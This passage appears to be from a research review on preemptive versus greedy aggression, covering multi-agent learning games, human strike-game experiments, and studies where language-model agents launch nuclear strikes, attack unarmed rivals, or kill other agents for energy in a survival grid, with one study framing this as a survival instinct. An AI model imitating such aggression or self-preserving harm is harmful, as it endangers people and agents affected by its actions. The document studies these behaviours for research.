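In the fifth run, one agent had a patch of greens to itself and two others shared a patch of fruit. The agent with the greens dropped some of them to one side. One fruit gatherer went to collect them, while the other traded undisturbed with the agent that had dropped them. When the researchers took control of the agent with the greens and stopped dropping any to the side, the fruit gatherer left out of the trade moved onto the squares that the traders needed.

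Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal lets others take some of its food because that food isn't worth defending. The pattern also appeared in three of ten further runs where one food was more plentiful than the other. The test shows that the gift kept the third agent away, but not that the giver intended this. Better trades may simply have followed the gifts.

Payment was possible because the agent with the greens had more than it needed and the interference did little lasting harm. In Territory, a hit permanently removes its target, so a rival that accepted payment could still gain by attacking afterwards.

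### Do aggressive habits carry over to new partners?

A policy learned with one set of partners may not work well with another. Garbus and Pollack tested this by keeping each agent's usual trading partner away from the campfire. Some new pairs traded almost as much as possible, while others traded nothing. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) that agents that seem to be improving may only be adapting more closely to one another.

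Some evidence suggests that aggression carries over to new partners. In the Chicken experiment by Rachum and colleagues, experienced agents kept attacking when beginners replaced the agents they used to dominate. The hostile agents in Territory: Rooms also did their damage among agents they had never met. However, no agent could learn during the Territory test, so it can show whether an old habit appears with new partners, but not whether the habit would fade if those partners turned out to be peaceful.

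Work since 2025 adds only indirect evidence. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) studies agents that cannot attack, some of which contribute to a public good while others only take from it. Contributors that had trained only with one another clustered much more strongly than those that had trained alongside defectors. In mixed groups, the same trained defectors had opposite effects on contributors depending on the contributors' training history. A hostile agent's effect on a new group may similarly depend on that group's past experience.

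High scores with unfamiliar partners do not show that agents are peaceful either. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in four worlds, including Territory: Rooms. Entrants trained their agents without access to the partners in the 51 final test scenarios, and eight of 23 teams beat the best existing agents. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) then estimated how well each entry coped with particular demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness. The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios with none of these demands, and some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each world.

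Agents that can adjust during an episode may not have fixed habits. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against a wide range of partners, and the agents learned to work out a good response to a new partner within a single episode, without further training. Whether this would make them less aggressive depends on the payoffs, since attacking is still the best response to a peaceful stranger when T exceeds R.

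## How can an attack from fear be told from an attack from greed?

In Gathering and in the commons game, tagging a rival both leaves more apples for the attacker and removes a threat, so we can't tell from the number of attacks which benefit the attacker learned to pursue.

Researchers still have to interpret identical shots in different ways. In their version of the commons game, Gao and Ventresca describe some agents' shots as punishment for depleting the apples, because the shooters give up reward to protect their community's resources. They attribute frequent shooting by agents at the edge of the network to selfishness, but those agents might also fire because others fire at them.

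One earlier result rules out fear as the motive. When only one of twelve agents in the commons had a working beam, it drove away rivals that could not tag it, so it was not preempting an attack. To find attacks made from fear alone, an experiment has to keep the danger of being attacked but remove the gain from attacking, as psychologists have done with people.

### The preemptive strike game

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game for two strangers at separate computers. Each starts with 1,500 yen and can press a red button within 60 seconds, without seeing what the other does. If neither presses, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, makes the other player lose 1,000 yen and disables the other's button.

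In the terms used earlier, R is 1,500, T is 1,400 and S is 500. If both players try to strike and are equally fast, each expects the average of 1,400 and 500, so P is 950. Greed is −100 and fear is 450, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. Attacking someone who would have held back loses a player 100 yen, so a player who cares only about money should attack only if the chance of being attacked is above 18%, and neither player has an obvious reason to attack first.

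A spiteful player might attack even without fear, since a successful attack leaves the attacker 900 yen ahead of the other player. To separate spite from fear, Simunovic and colleagues ran a second version in which only one player had a button. That player could do the same harm at the same price but could not be attacked. Half of the 32 participants attacked when both players had buttons, compared with one of 26 when the other player had none.

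### Should the players have been afraid?

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested 176 Japanese students, who started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked. The researchers first grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Overall, 19.3% attacked, and the rate was exactly the same against members of their own group and the other group. The 2013 study had found a similar result in a second experiment with 132 people, with 32% attacking members of the other group and 29% attacking members of their own.

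In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play alone or in groups of three that made a joint decision. The researchers expected more attacks against groups, because people tend to think groups are more hostile than individuals. About 40% of individuals attacked another individual. The rates were similar when an individual faced a group and when two groups faced each other, but groups facing an individual attacked about twice as often.

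Greed does not easily explain this, since attackers still gained nothing. Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations based on fear. The groups may have been afraid because they had more to lose, as a lone player's strike cost a group 1,200 yen in total, three times what the group's strike cost the lone player. The groups may also have expected a lone opponent to be frightened enough to attack, which is Schelling's fear of being feared. The experiment did not test either explanation.

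*The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) describes a version by Nir Halevy in which each player received $3 if neither attacked. Otherwise, the first to attack got $2.50 and the other got $0.50. Half of the control group attacked.

The table gives the attack threshold p* for each set of payoffs, assuming that players who both try to strike are equally fast.

| Experiment | Neither strikes | Striker | Victim | p* | Share who attacked |
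|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first study | ¥1,500 | ¥1,400 | ¥500 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | ¥500 | ¥400 | ¥100 | 0.40 | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | ¥1,000 | ¥900 | ¥500 | 0.33 | 19% |
| Halevy, control group | $3 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 0.33 | 50% |

In two of the four experiments, attacking was the better choice, given how many others attacked. In the first study, a player facing a random opponent could expect 1,175 yen from attacking and 1,000 from waiting. Nobody would have needed to attack if everyone had held back, but the fear of being attacked was justified. Among the 176 students, by contrast, a player could expect about 861 yen from attacking and about 904 from waiting.

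*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* suggests that its attack rate was low because victims had less to lose. The evidence in the table is mixed. Mifune and colleagues had the highest threshold and still saw an attack rate of about 40%, but their players had first gone through a rehearsal in which everyone experienced someone else pressing the button first, which may have made the danger more vivid. A single experiment that varied only the damage would be a better test.

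### When people attack an unarmed opponent

*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (Liu, Song and Li, 2022) repeated the comparison between armed and unarmed opponents with 140 students in China. Striking and being struck each cost the same proportion of a player's money as in the original 2013 study. Of the students, 56.5% attacked an armed opponent and 32.4% attacked an unarmed one. Facing an armed opponent thus raised the attack rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 46 in the original study.

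The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues asked players to protect their money and described pressing the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. Players might therefore have suspected a threat even from opponents who had no button. If so, some of the attacks on these opponents came from fear.

Liu and colleagues let everyone play again with an added blue button, which cost each player 10 coins and prevented any further attack. Only 13% now attacked an armed opponent, while 46% chose the blue button. Against an unarmed opponent, 17% attacked and 11% chose blue. Most people who acted on a threat apparently preferred protection to doing harm.

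In *War or Peace*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) also offered a blue button to players who had already attacked, and many switched to it. The players, who were American, Chinese and Japanese students, knew only their opponent's nationality. Unlike the players sorted by taste in paintings, the Chinese and Japanese students attacked foreigners more often than compatriots. Real groups have a history, and students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive attacked more.

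Kashihara and Shimizu (2024) object that a later switch may not show why someone attacked. In their game, 1,153 people in Japan could attack, defend or do nothing from the start. Attackers gave up 100 points and took 400 from the opponent, but gained no protection. Defenders also gave up 100 points and blocked any attack. About 13% of players attacked. The share who defended was 41.5% against a Japanese opponent and 47.8% against an immigrant, a difference that did not meet the study's standard for significance.

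Attacking never increased a player's points or safety in that game, so the 13% were probably spiteful, careless or confused. Any experiment on preemption needs to measure this background rate, because a raw count of attacks would include attacks made for these reasons.

### Fear as an emotion and fear as a payoff

So far, fear in this game has meant the payoff difference P − S, which does not always match the emotion. Halevy found that people induced to feel fear attacked 49% of the time, no more than the control group, while people induced to feel hope attacked 31% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that players who reported more worry about the other player's button attacked more, but they measured this worry after the choice, so it could partly be a justification. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) found that in a group version of the game, a threat made people more fearful and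 more hopeful without changing how often they attacked.

Asking attackers about their motives gives similarly incomplete answers. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, the 34 attackers recalled more worry about the other player's speed than did those who held back (5.5 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). Half of the attackers said they would be happier with mutual restraint than with a successful strike, which fits fear. Five preferred the successful strike, which fits spite. The other twelve rated the two outcomes equally, which doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

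*Conjecturing Harmful Intent and Preemptive Strike in Paranoia* asked players about their opponent's intentions before revealing what the opponent had done, so the opponent's action could not influence their answers. Attackers still presumed that their opponents meant harm. People with more paranoid thoughts were more likely to presume harm, but not significantly more likely to attack.

Outside the laboratory, people also have reasons to claim that they acted in self-defence. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* examines how leaders win support for aggression against groups that pose no threat. Romano and De Dreu (2026), in *Intentions poorly explain how and why people engage in ... violence*, question whether people in a conflict act on the intentions they report. The same doubt applies to language models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the reasons models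 gave in a conflict game were split between striking first as a precaution and trying to keep cooperating. How an agent responds to a change in its opponent's weapons is better evidence of its motive than the explanation it gives.

### Striking first over many rounds

Trust and arms races can develop only over repeated decisions. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) had pairs of players earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could deactivate the other. The deactivated player lost all earnings so far, earned much less from then on and could never retaliate. Four versions of the game separated the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. Abbink and de Haan found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report that up to 80% of players in the earlier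 experiment deactivated the other player, although doing so brought no material gain.

Abbink, Dong and Huang then added weapons. Players could buy one "rocket" per round for 12 rounds, and a strike succeeded only if the striker had more rockets. A strike with equal numbers destroyed both players, and a strike with fewer destroyed only the striker. In 13 of 29 pairs, one player struck, and in nine of these the striker acted as soon as they were one rocket ahead.

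These strikes seem to come from fear, but they are closer to preventive than preemptive attacks. A player with more rockets was safe for the moment but risked being overtaken or having to buy more rockets to stay ahead. When one player started with half a rocket more, so that a single purchase could reverse the lead, strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs.

The timing of a strike can also reveal its motive. Three players in the original version struck in the final round, when they were ahead and had no later rounds to fear. They paid A$1.50 to destroy the other player's earnings and gained nothing, and Abbink and colleagues say their motive may have been spite. An experimenter could use timing to test trained agents too, by showing them how much of an episode remains. An agent that attacks from fear should stop once no rival has time to attack it.

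### Four cells for trained agents

The strike game varies whether the opponent is armed but never makes an attack profitable. A test for learning agents should vary both whether the opponent is armed and whether an attack is profitable, giving four conditions. The closest published experiments with trained agents cover only parts of this proposed test.

| | Removing the rival brings more apples | Removing the rival brings no extra apples |
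|---|---|---|
| **Rival can tag** | Greed alone: attack. Fear alone: attack if the rival is likely enough to attack. | Greed alone: hold fire. Fear alone: attack if the rival is likely enough to attack. |
| **Rival cannot tag** | Greed alone: attack. Fear alone: hold fire. | Greed alone: hold fire. Fear alone: hold fire. |

Gathering belongs in the top left cell, where greed and fear both favour attack. The run with a single armed agent in the commons belongs in the bottom left. The strike game, played by people, covers the two cells on the right, which matter most for detecting preemption.

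An experimenter could make removing a rival unprofitable by giving each agent apples of its own colour that nobody else can pick. Suppose a peaceful agent collects 10 apples, attacking takes time worth 1 apple, and a victim ends up with 3. With private apples, T is 9 and P is 6, the average of 9 and 3. If the apples are shared and a successful attacker collects 4 more, T is 13 and P is 8. The table shows how many more apples an agent expects from attacking than from holding fire when half of the armed rivals are hostile.

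| | Shared apples | Private apples |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival can tag** | +4 | +1 |
| **Rival cannot tag** | +3 | −1 |

Sharing the apples raises greed from −1 to 3, but it also raises fear from 3 to 5 because the winner of each exchange now gets more. In both cells on the left, an agent may also attack nearly every rival it meets, so fear can raise the attack rate only slightly. The difference between the two cells on the right is therefore the clearest measure of fear.

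With private apples, attacking an armed rival is worthwhile only if more than 25% of armed rivals are hostile. Two learners that have settled into peace would not attack each other in the top right cell, even if they would readily preempt against a different rival. The experimenter should therefore vary the share of armed rivals that are hostile and check whether attacks become common above roughly 25%, a change that greed alone would not produce.

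The agents must also have a way to tell armed rivals from unarmed ones, such as colour, and must meet both kinds in training. Otherwise an agent that has met only armed rivals may shoot an unarmed one out of habit, which would look like greed. Leibo and colleagues tested agents against unfamiliar rivals in Melting Pot after learning had stopped, and the same method could show whether a trained agent responds to the colour. Training separate agents in each cell instead tests whether the incentives in that cell produce attacks at all.

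Even an attack in the top right cell could be retaliation or prevention. Counting only attacks made before the rival has fired would exclude direct retaliation. Comparing attacks on rivals that are turning to aim with attacks on armed rivals that are facing away would then help separate a response to immediate danger from a general policy of removing any rival with a beam.

Psychologists have used a similar method to separate motives in children. In *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression*, 158 children played two video games in which they could hold down a pedal to "zap" a simulated peer and stop it from earning points. One game measured proactive aggression by having the child compete with the peer for the most points, and the other measured reactive aggression. A preemptive zap would not fit neatly into either category, because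 it is defensive but comes before any provocation.

### How close have published experiments come?

Some experiments with learning agents set greed and fear separately. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) fixed the payoffs for mutual cooperation (R) at 3 and mutual defection (P) at 1. It then changed the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (T) and cooperating with a defector (S) to create a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt and a game of Chicken. Each game involved a single decision, so agents did not need to find a rival or disable it before it could act.

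*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) models something closer to an actual attack. Its agents choose between farming and invading one another's land. An invader receives a bonus, and the victim receives a larger penalty. Setting the bonus to zero would not remove greed as a motive, because conquered land also increases the reward from farming.

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) may contain the closest match for the top right cell. In a variant with no clear incentive to compete, trained agents did not seek out their opponent but almost always attacked if it came within range. This could be fear, or the agents may have learned to attack anything nearby. Giving them an opponent that could not attack would help distinguish the two.

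In another variant, agents attacked constantly when no opponent was in range but almost stopped when one was. These agents were peaceful, but their overall attack rate would have made them look aggressive. The four-cell test should therefore count only attacks on an opponent within range.

### Does the motive matter to a reward-maximiser?

An agent trained by reward chooses only by comparing estimated returns, and greed and fear are two parts of that sum. Treating them as separate motives is still useful because they depend on different features of the environment, so they determine which changes would stop the attacks.

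In the example with shared apples and armed rivals, attacking gains the agent 4 more apples than holding fire. Disarming the rivals reduces this advantage to 3, so the agent keeps attacking and no longer faces return fire. Making the apples private instead reduces it to 1, so attacking is still better while half of the rivals are hostile. Making both changes reduces it to −1, so holding fire is better. If the apples are private, making the rivals less hostile might be enough without disarming them, because holding fire is better once fewer than 25% of them attack.

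An agent that becomes more threatening may also provoke a fearful rival or deter a rival. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game in which aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other if conflict causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression by one side discourages it in the other.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* raises the possibility that disarming unilaterally could prevent attacks made from fear, since hardly anyone in the 2013 study attacked an unarmed opponent. But those opponents could never rearm. In the rocket experiment, players who started slightly weaker could still buy weapons, and the stronger player often attacked before they had the chance.

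## Do language-model agents strike first in games of conflict?

Several recent experiments have tested how readily language-model agents attack before they have learned anything from playing the game. The settings range from a two-option game to simulated nuclear crises.

### A game that ends at the first attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, the political scientist Maxim Chupilkin had language models play a very simple version of the security dilemma. In each period, two agents choose at the same time between attacking and doing nothing. The game ends at the first attack or after ten periods, but Chupilkin told the agents only that the number of periods was unknown. He gave them a ranking of outcomes instead of numerical payoffs: attacking alone is best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

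Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them post public messages. Four models played 20 games in each condition, always against copies of themselves. The table shows the percentage of games in which at least one agent attacked.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
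| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Models varied widely around the average. In the basic game, Sonnet never attacked, while GPT-5 nearly always fought. But once the agents knew how long the game would last, every game ended in war.

Adding a third agent would have raised the war rate even if no agent had become more aggressive, because one attack is enough to start a war. If each model had attacked as often as in the two-agent game, the overall rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%. It rose to 81.3% because agents also attacked more often, with 62% of them attacking compared with 49% in the two-agent game. Sonnet accounts for most of the rise beyond 71%.

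Most attacks came immediately. In the two-agent game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, when the agents had no experience with each other. Even when the agents knew when the game would end, 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period and only one in the last. Few agents kept the peace and then betrayed their partner at the end.

First-period wars fell from 51 to 33 when agents could send messages. These 33 made up all but one of the wars in this condition. Reassuring messages cannot explain the drop, because agents could read each other's messages only in the next period. The mention of a message channel may have made the game seem more cooperative, or the agents may have held back because they expected to talk later.

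### What the payoff ranking leaves open

Within a single period, Chupilkin's game ranks outcomes as a Prisoner's Dilemma does, so greed and fear both favour attack. The game is then over, so the victim cannot retaliate. One of GPT-5's explanations from the three-agent game included both motives: attacking "gives my best outcome" if the others do nothing and "avoids my worst" if any of them attacks. We therefore cannot tell from an attack in this game whether the agent was acting from fear.

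The rules also don't say how payoffs add up over several periods, which could change which game the agents are playing. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1. If only the final outcome counts, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If agents collect a payoff in every period, ten periods of peace are worth 30, while attacking a peaceful rival at the start is worth 4. The choice between attacking at once and never attacking is then a Stag Hunt, and attacking is better only if the rival is more than 96% likely to attack at once.

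Sonnet's explanations fit the second reading. One described attacking as giving up "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes" for a single best one. Some of the difference between Sonnet and GPT-5 may therefore come from how each model interpreted the incomplete rules rather than from different attitudes to conflict.

The same gap affects the games with a known end. Gemini reasoned backwards from period 10, when both agents should attack, so neither has a reason to hold back in period 9, and so on back to period 1. This is the textbook argument for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which play continues after a betrayal, but here an attack ends the game and gives up all later payoffs. If payoffs add up, an agent that holds back in period 9 with a peaceful rival gets 3, then 2 when both attack in period 10, for a total of 5. Attacking in period 9 gets it only 4. Two agents could therefore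 keep the peace for nine periods without either gaining by attacking sooner. The textbook argument holds if only the final outcome counts, but the models had no instruction to treat the game that way.

Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private explanations by the phrases they contained. In the two-agent game, 50.8% were about trying to cooperate when the end is unknown, and 27.9% were about precaution or preemption. With three agents, the share about precaution or preemption rose to 34.4%.

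These percentages are hard to relate to attacks because an agent in a peaceful game wrote ten explanations, while most attackers wrote only one. The 80 two-agent games should have produced about 670 explanations, of which roughly 190 used precautionary language. Agents attacked only 79 times, so more than half of the precautionary explanations must have come from agents that were not attacking at the time.

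### When the briefing warns of a first strike

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made the fear of a first strike explicit. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

Each turn, an agent assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides acted at the same time. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a side won the game if its lead was large enough. Occasionally, a nuclear-level action turned out one to three steps more extreme than the agent had chosen, and only that agent knew it was an accident.

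In one of the seven scenarios, agents had 15 turns, and a briefing told them that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike. It said that whichever side struck first would probably survive and dominate, while hesitating meant facing annihilation. The scenario thus combined an imminent threat with a large first-strike advantage, the standard conditions for a preemptive attack.

The models reacted very differently. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 in the fourth turn. Its stated reasons were that the time for preemption was running out and that GPT-5.2 had announced a "Final Nuclear Warning" three turns in a row. This was the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 also reached that level in this scenario, but only because an accident raised its choice by one step.

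Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their original positions. It reasoned that its intelligence reports were uncertain and that acting on a false one could start the war it was trying to prevent. By the fourth turn, it was describing something close to Jervis's security dilemma, in which each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a coming attack. It later escalated gradually and won.

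Claude had some basis for its doubts, because the briefing was inconsistent. The scenario described the reports of an attack as highly reliable, but the profile of Claude's state described its intelligence as having "significant gaps". Gemini was playing the same state when it launched, so the same material could support either model's choice.

Gemini's attack looks preemptive, but Payne's rules gave no special protection to the side that struck first. Only the briefing described a first-strike advantage. The rules rewarded the more forceful action in every scenario, so an agent had a reason to escalate even if it did not expect an attack.

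### What deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne reports the same change in the first-strike scenario, where GPT-5.2 de-escalated without a deadline, but none of the 21 games was an open-ended version of that scenario.

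Deadlines may not be the whole cause. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines involved threats of annihilation, the overthrow of the government, or a winner-take-all contest. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

The motive is clearer in one of these games, where GPT-5.2 and Claude were competing for mineral deposits that would go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It ordered a tactical nuclear strike, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won. Fear of a later attack cannot explain this strike, just as it cannot explain the strikes in the final round of the rocket experiment, but unlike those players, GPT-5.2 had a prize to gain.

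No model in any game chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any of them took, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

### Attacking a rival that cannot strike back

An agent that attacks a dangerous rival may be responding to the threat, but it may also attack harmless rivals. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch destroyed the rival and won the game, and the rival could not retaliate.

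Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, and the model chose one action in the tenth and final round. Its side was losing badly, tied, or winning by 55% to 10%. When winning, the model could keep its lead by matching the rival's conventional forces, so it had no need to launch. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of three of the models launched.

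| Model and language | Losing | Tied | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | 90 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, English | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, English | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, Japanese | 100 | 93 | 97 |

In the last column, the models had no nuclear attack to fear and no victory to secure, yet GPT-5.2 launched in every English run. In the strike game of Simunovic and colleagues, only one of 26 people attacked an opponent who had no button. The comparison is loose, because those people had to pay to attack, whereas the models lost nothing by launching and were told in the prompt that their leaders expected a win. But if a model attacks harmless rivals this often, its attacks on armed rivals are weak evidence of fear.

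The language effect seems to come mainly from the language the model reasons in. Touchent put Sonnet in the winning position, gave it an English prompt, and told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and in 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The instruction also made a large difference, since Sonnet had launched in only 40% of English runs without it.

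Reasoning in Japanese contained more moral language, such as references to the people a launch would kill. Within the English runs, moral language was also associated with fewer launches. In its 30 English runs in the winning position, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 with moral words and 11 of the 17 without them. Touchent does not treat this as proof that the words caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and decision together.

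Switching away from English did not always make models more cautious. From the winning position, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in all its French and Portuguese runs and in 53% of its English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so the translated wording could explain some of these differences, but not the effect of reasoning in Japanese from an English prompt.

### How much depends on the question

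Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. In each of 76 crisis scenarios, eight models recommended one of five actions for a real nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. They asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time.

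The share of responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use was recommended in less than 2% of each model's responses, and Claude never recommended it.

All three nuclear studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games with deadlines, but it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its responses to Jensen and colleagues. The rates are not directly comparable because the decisions were different, but a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons in one setting is clearly a poor predictor of what it will do in another.

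Models often answered the same question differently. All five responses agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some responses and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a reason for caution about Payne's results, which rest on only a few games per scenario.

The country the model advised also mattered. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference a bias, because states have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be strategically appropriate.

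They also tested the effect of fear more directly by telling the models that the crisis threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The added text both describes a danger and suggests a nuclear response, so either could have caused the increase. The scenarios also have no opposing player, so the benchmark measures a tendency to escalate, not to strike first.

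Older models also escalated erratically. According to Jensen and colleagues, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most models in their wargames escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

### Knowing the rules and following the game

A model that explains its choice in strategic terms may still have misunderstood the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which companies race to develop AI, choosing in each round between slow, safe development and fast, risky development. Before interpreting any choices, they tested how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game.

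| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The last task is the kind of calculation used to find the attack threshold p*. A model with these weaknesses could correctly explain why a first strike can be worthwhile but misjudge whether one is worthwhile now.

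The test covered one small model in a game without attacks, so larger models may do much better. The problem is less serious in Chupilkin's game, where most attacks came in the first period and there was nothing to keep track of. It matters more in Payne's game, where territory, military strength and the rival's record of keeping its word changed from turn to turn.

Pham and colleagues found that newer models were very sensitive to how the prompt described the executive in charge of the company. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-seeking one raised the share of risky choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. When people played the same game, their willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, had almost no relation to their choices.

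Payne's briefings contain descriptions of this kind for two leaders. One is cautious and deliberative, while the other is unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Gemini often described its own unpredictability as a deliberate strategy, but when it played the second leader, its briefing had already described that leader as unpredictable, and Claude wrote something similar in that role. But each model played both leaders, and Payne found that the models' distinctive styles persisted in either role.

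Payne also tried to make the models' stated reasons more informative by having each model write its assessment first and giving that text back to it when it made its decision. The model therefore could not invent the assessment afterwards to justify its choice. But the decisions did not always follow from the assessments. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was failing and continued with it anyway.

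None of these five studies compared games that differed only in whether the rival could attack, as the four-cell test for trained agents would. Chupilkin's game would cover the two cells without greed if mutual restraint were the best outcome and the agent were told, in half of the games, that its rival could not attack.

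## Do language-model agents attack when they share a world or a computer?

Chupilkin's and Payne's agents could do little except escalate or hold back. Other researchers have given language-model agents a world to live in or a job to finish, where attacking was one option among many. Some of these agents attacked too, but few of the attacks look preemptive.

### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Standing still for a step uses 1 unit of energy, moving uses 2, and stepping onto a food source gains 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. It can give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to create a new agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell agents to survive or give them any other goal.

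In runs of 1,000 steps with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, mainly when it was sharing less. GPT-4.1-mini never attacked.

In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Neither could live for more than about 20 steps on its own energy. An agent that killed the other immediately could roughly double its survival time, but would still starve. They ran the test with their usual prompt and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

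| Model | Usual prompt: attack | Usual prompt: gift | Game prompt: attack | Game prompt: gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

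These percentages come from very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations they give for the number of gifts fit exactly six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with the usual prompt and in one of six with the game prompt. If the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear about 8% of the time. The zeros are also weak evidence, because a model that attacks in a third of trials would show no attacks in six trials about 9% of the time.

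GPT-4o attacked less often when told it was playing a game, so Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often whether or not it was told this. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested.

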